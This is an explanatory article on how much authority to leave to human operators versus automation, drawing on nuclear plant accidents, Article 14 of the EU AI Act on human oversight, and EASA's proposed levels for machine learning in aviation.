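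Designers in Germany and Britain have traditionally aimed for plants in which operators don't have to act during the first 30 minutes of an accident. American designers have worked out how long operators would need to notice, diagnose and correct each kind of fault, and automated the response if operators would have less time than that. Some newer reactors, such as the Westinghouse AP1000, use gravity and natural circulation to cool the core for 72 hours without operator action.

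The reason for the delay is that people diagnose faults badly when they have only a few minutes. A handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983 gives rough probabilities that a control-room crew will fail to diagnose an abnormal event:

| Time since the event | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed it |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | nearly certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
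| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |

These figures are mostly expert judgement, and the performance of real crews is probably less regular than the steady tenfold improvement suggests. They also depend on the assumption that more time leads to a better diagnosis, which fails if the instruments are misleading.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania used their authority to override a correct automatic response. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the emergency pumps started automatically. The operators wrongly concluded from a gauge that the system held too much water, so they cut the flow, and part of the core melted. Plants later introduced stricter conditions for operators to check before turning such pumps down.

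At Fukushima in 2011 the automatic shutdown also worked, but the tsunami then disabled most of the plant's electrical power. The operators used car batteries to read instruments and fire engines to pump in water. No automatic system at the plant could have improvised these measures, although they didn't prevent three cores from melting. The tsunami had struck all the reactors together, and pairs of reactors shared a control room, so the staff had to handle several emergencies at once. A crew large enough to manage one damaged reactor may be too small when several are damaged.

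In nuclear plants, automation makes the urgent decisions and people make those that need a wider view. This division doesn't fully work for airliners, because some emergencies, such as the one that ended with a landing on the Hudson River, require a new decision in the first minute.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that develop AI systems classified as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, degree of autonomy and setting. The developer can build them into the system or specify them for the organization that uses it.

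The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware that they may trust its output too much
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A separate article requires users of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. These requirements involve much more than having a person watch a screen, and the warning about excessive trust is consistent with research on automation. But the law sets no minimum reaction time and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. A company with 35 agents could comply with the wording and still have too few during a power cut, unless regulators interpret "effectively"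 to include such events.

The stop button also depends on the system having a safe state to stop in. A factory machine usually has one. Stopping an AI system that controls part of a power grid might cause a blackout, so the designers would have to provide a simpler system to take over.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including safety components in the supply of electricity. The date is now 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

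Aircraft and cars are mostly outside this timetable and remain under their own safety laws. The Act requires the European Commission to take provisions such as Article 14 into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

### EASA's proposed rules for machine learning

In guidance published in 2024, EASA sorted uses of AI in aviation by how much authority they leave to people. Level 1 systems only assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team. At the upper end of Level 2, the system can make some decisions itself while the person supervises. At Level 3, the person can step in only after an alert, or has no role at all.

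In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for detailed rules on AI, partly to meet the requirements of the AI Act, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. Developers would have to provide evidence about their training data, how they trained and tested the model, and whether people can understand and oversee it. The proposal is not binding until the authorities adopt it. EASA planned further rules to apply it to particular parts of aviation.

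Under such rules, a manufacturer could use a trained network to suggest a diversion airport or warn that a pilot looks drowsy, because a pilot would still make the decision. A network that landed an airliner after its only pilot collapsed would have nobody to supervise it, so it would belong in Level 3, which the proposal doesn't cover.
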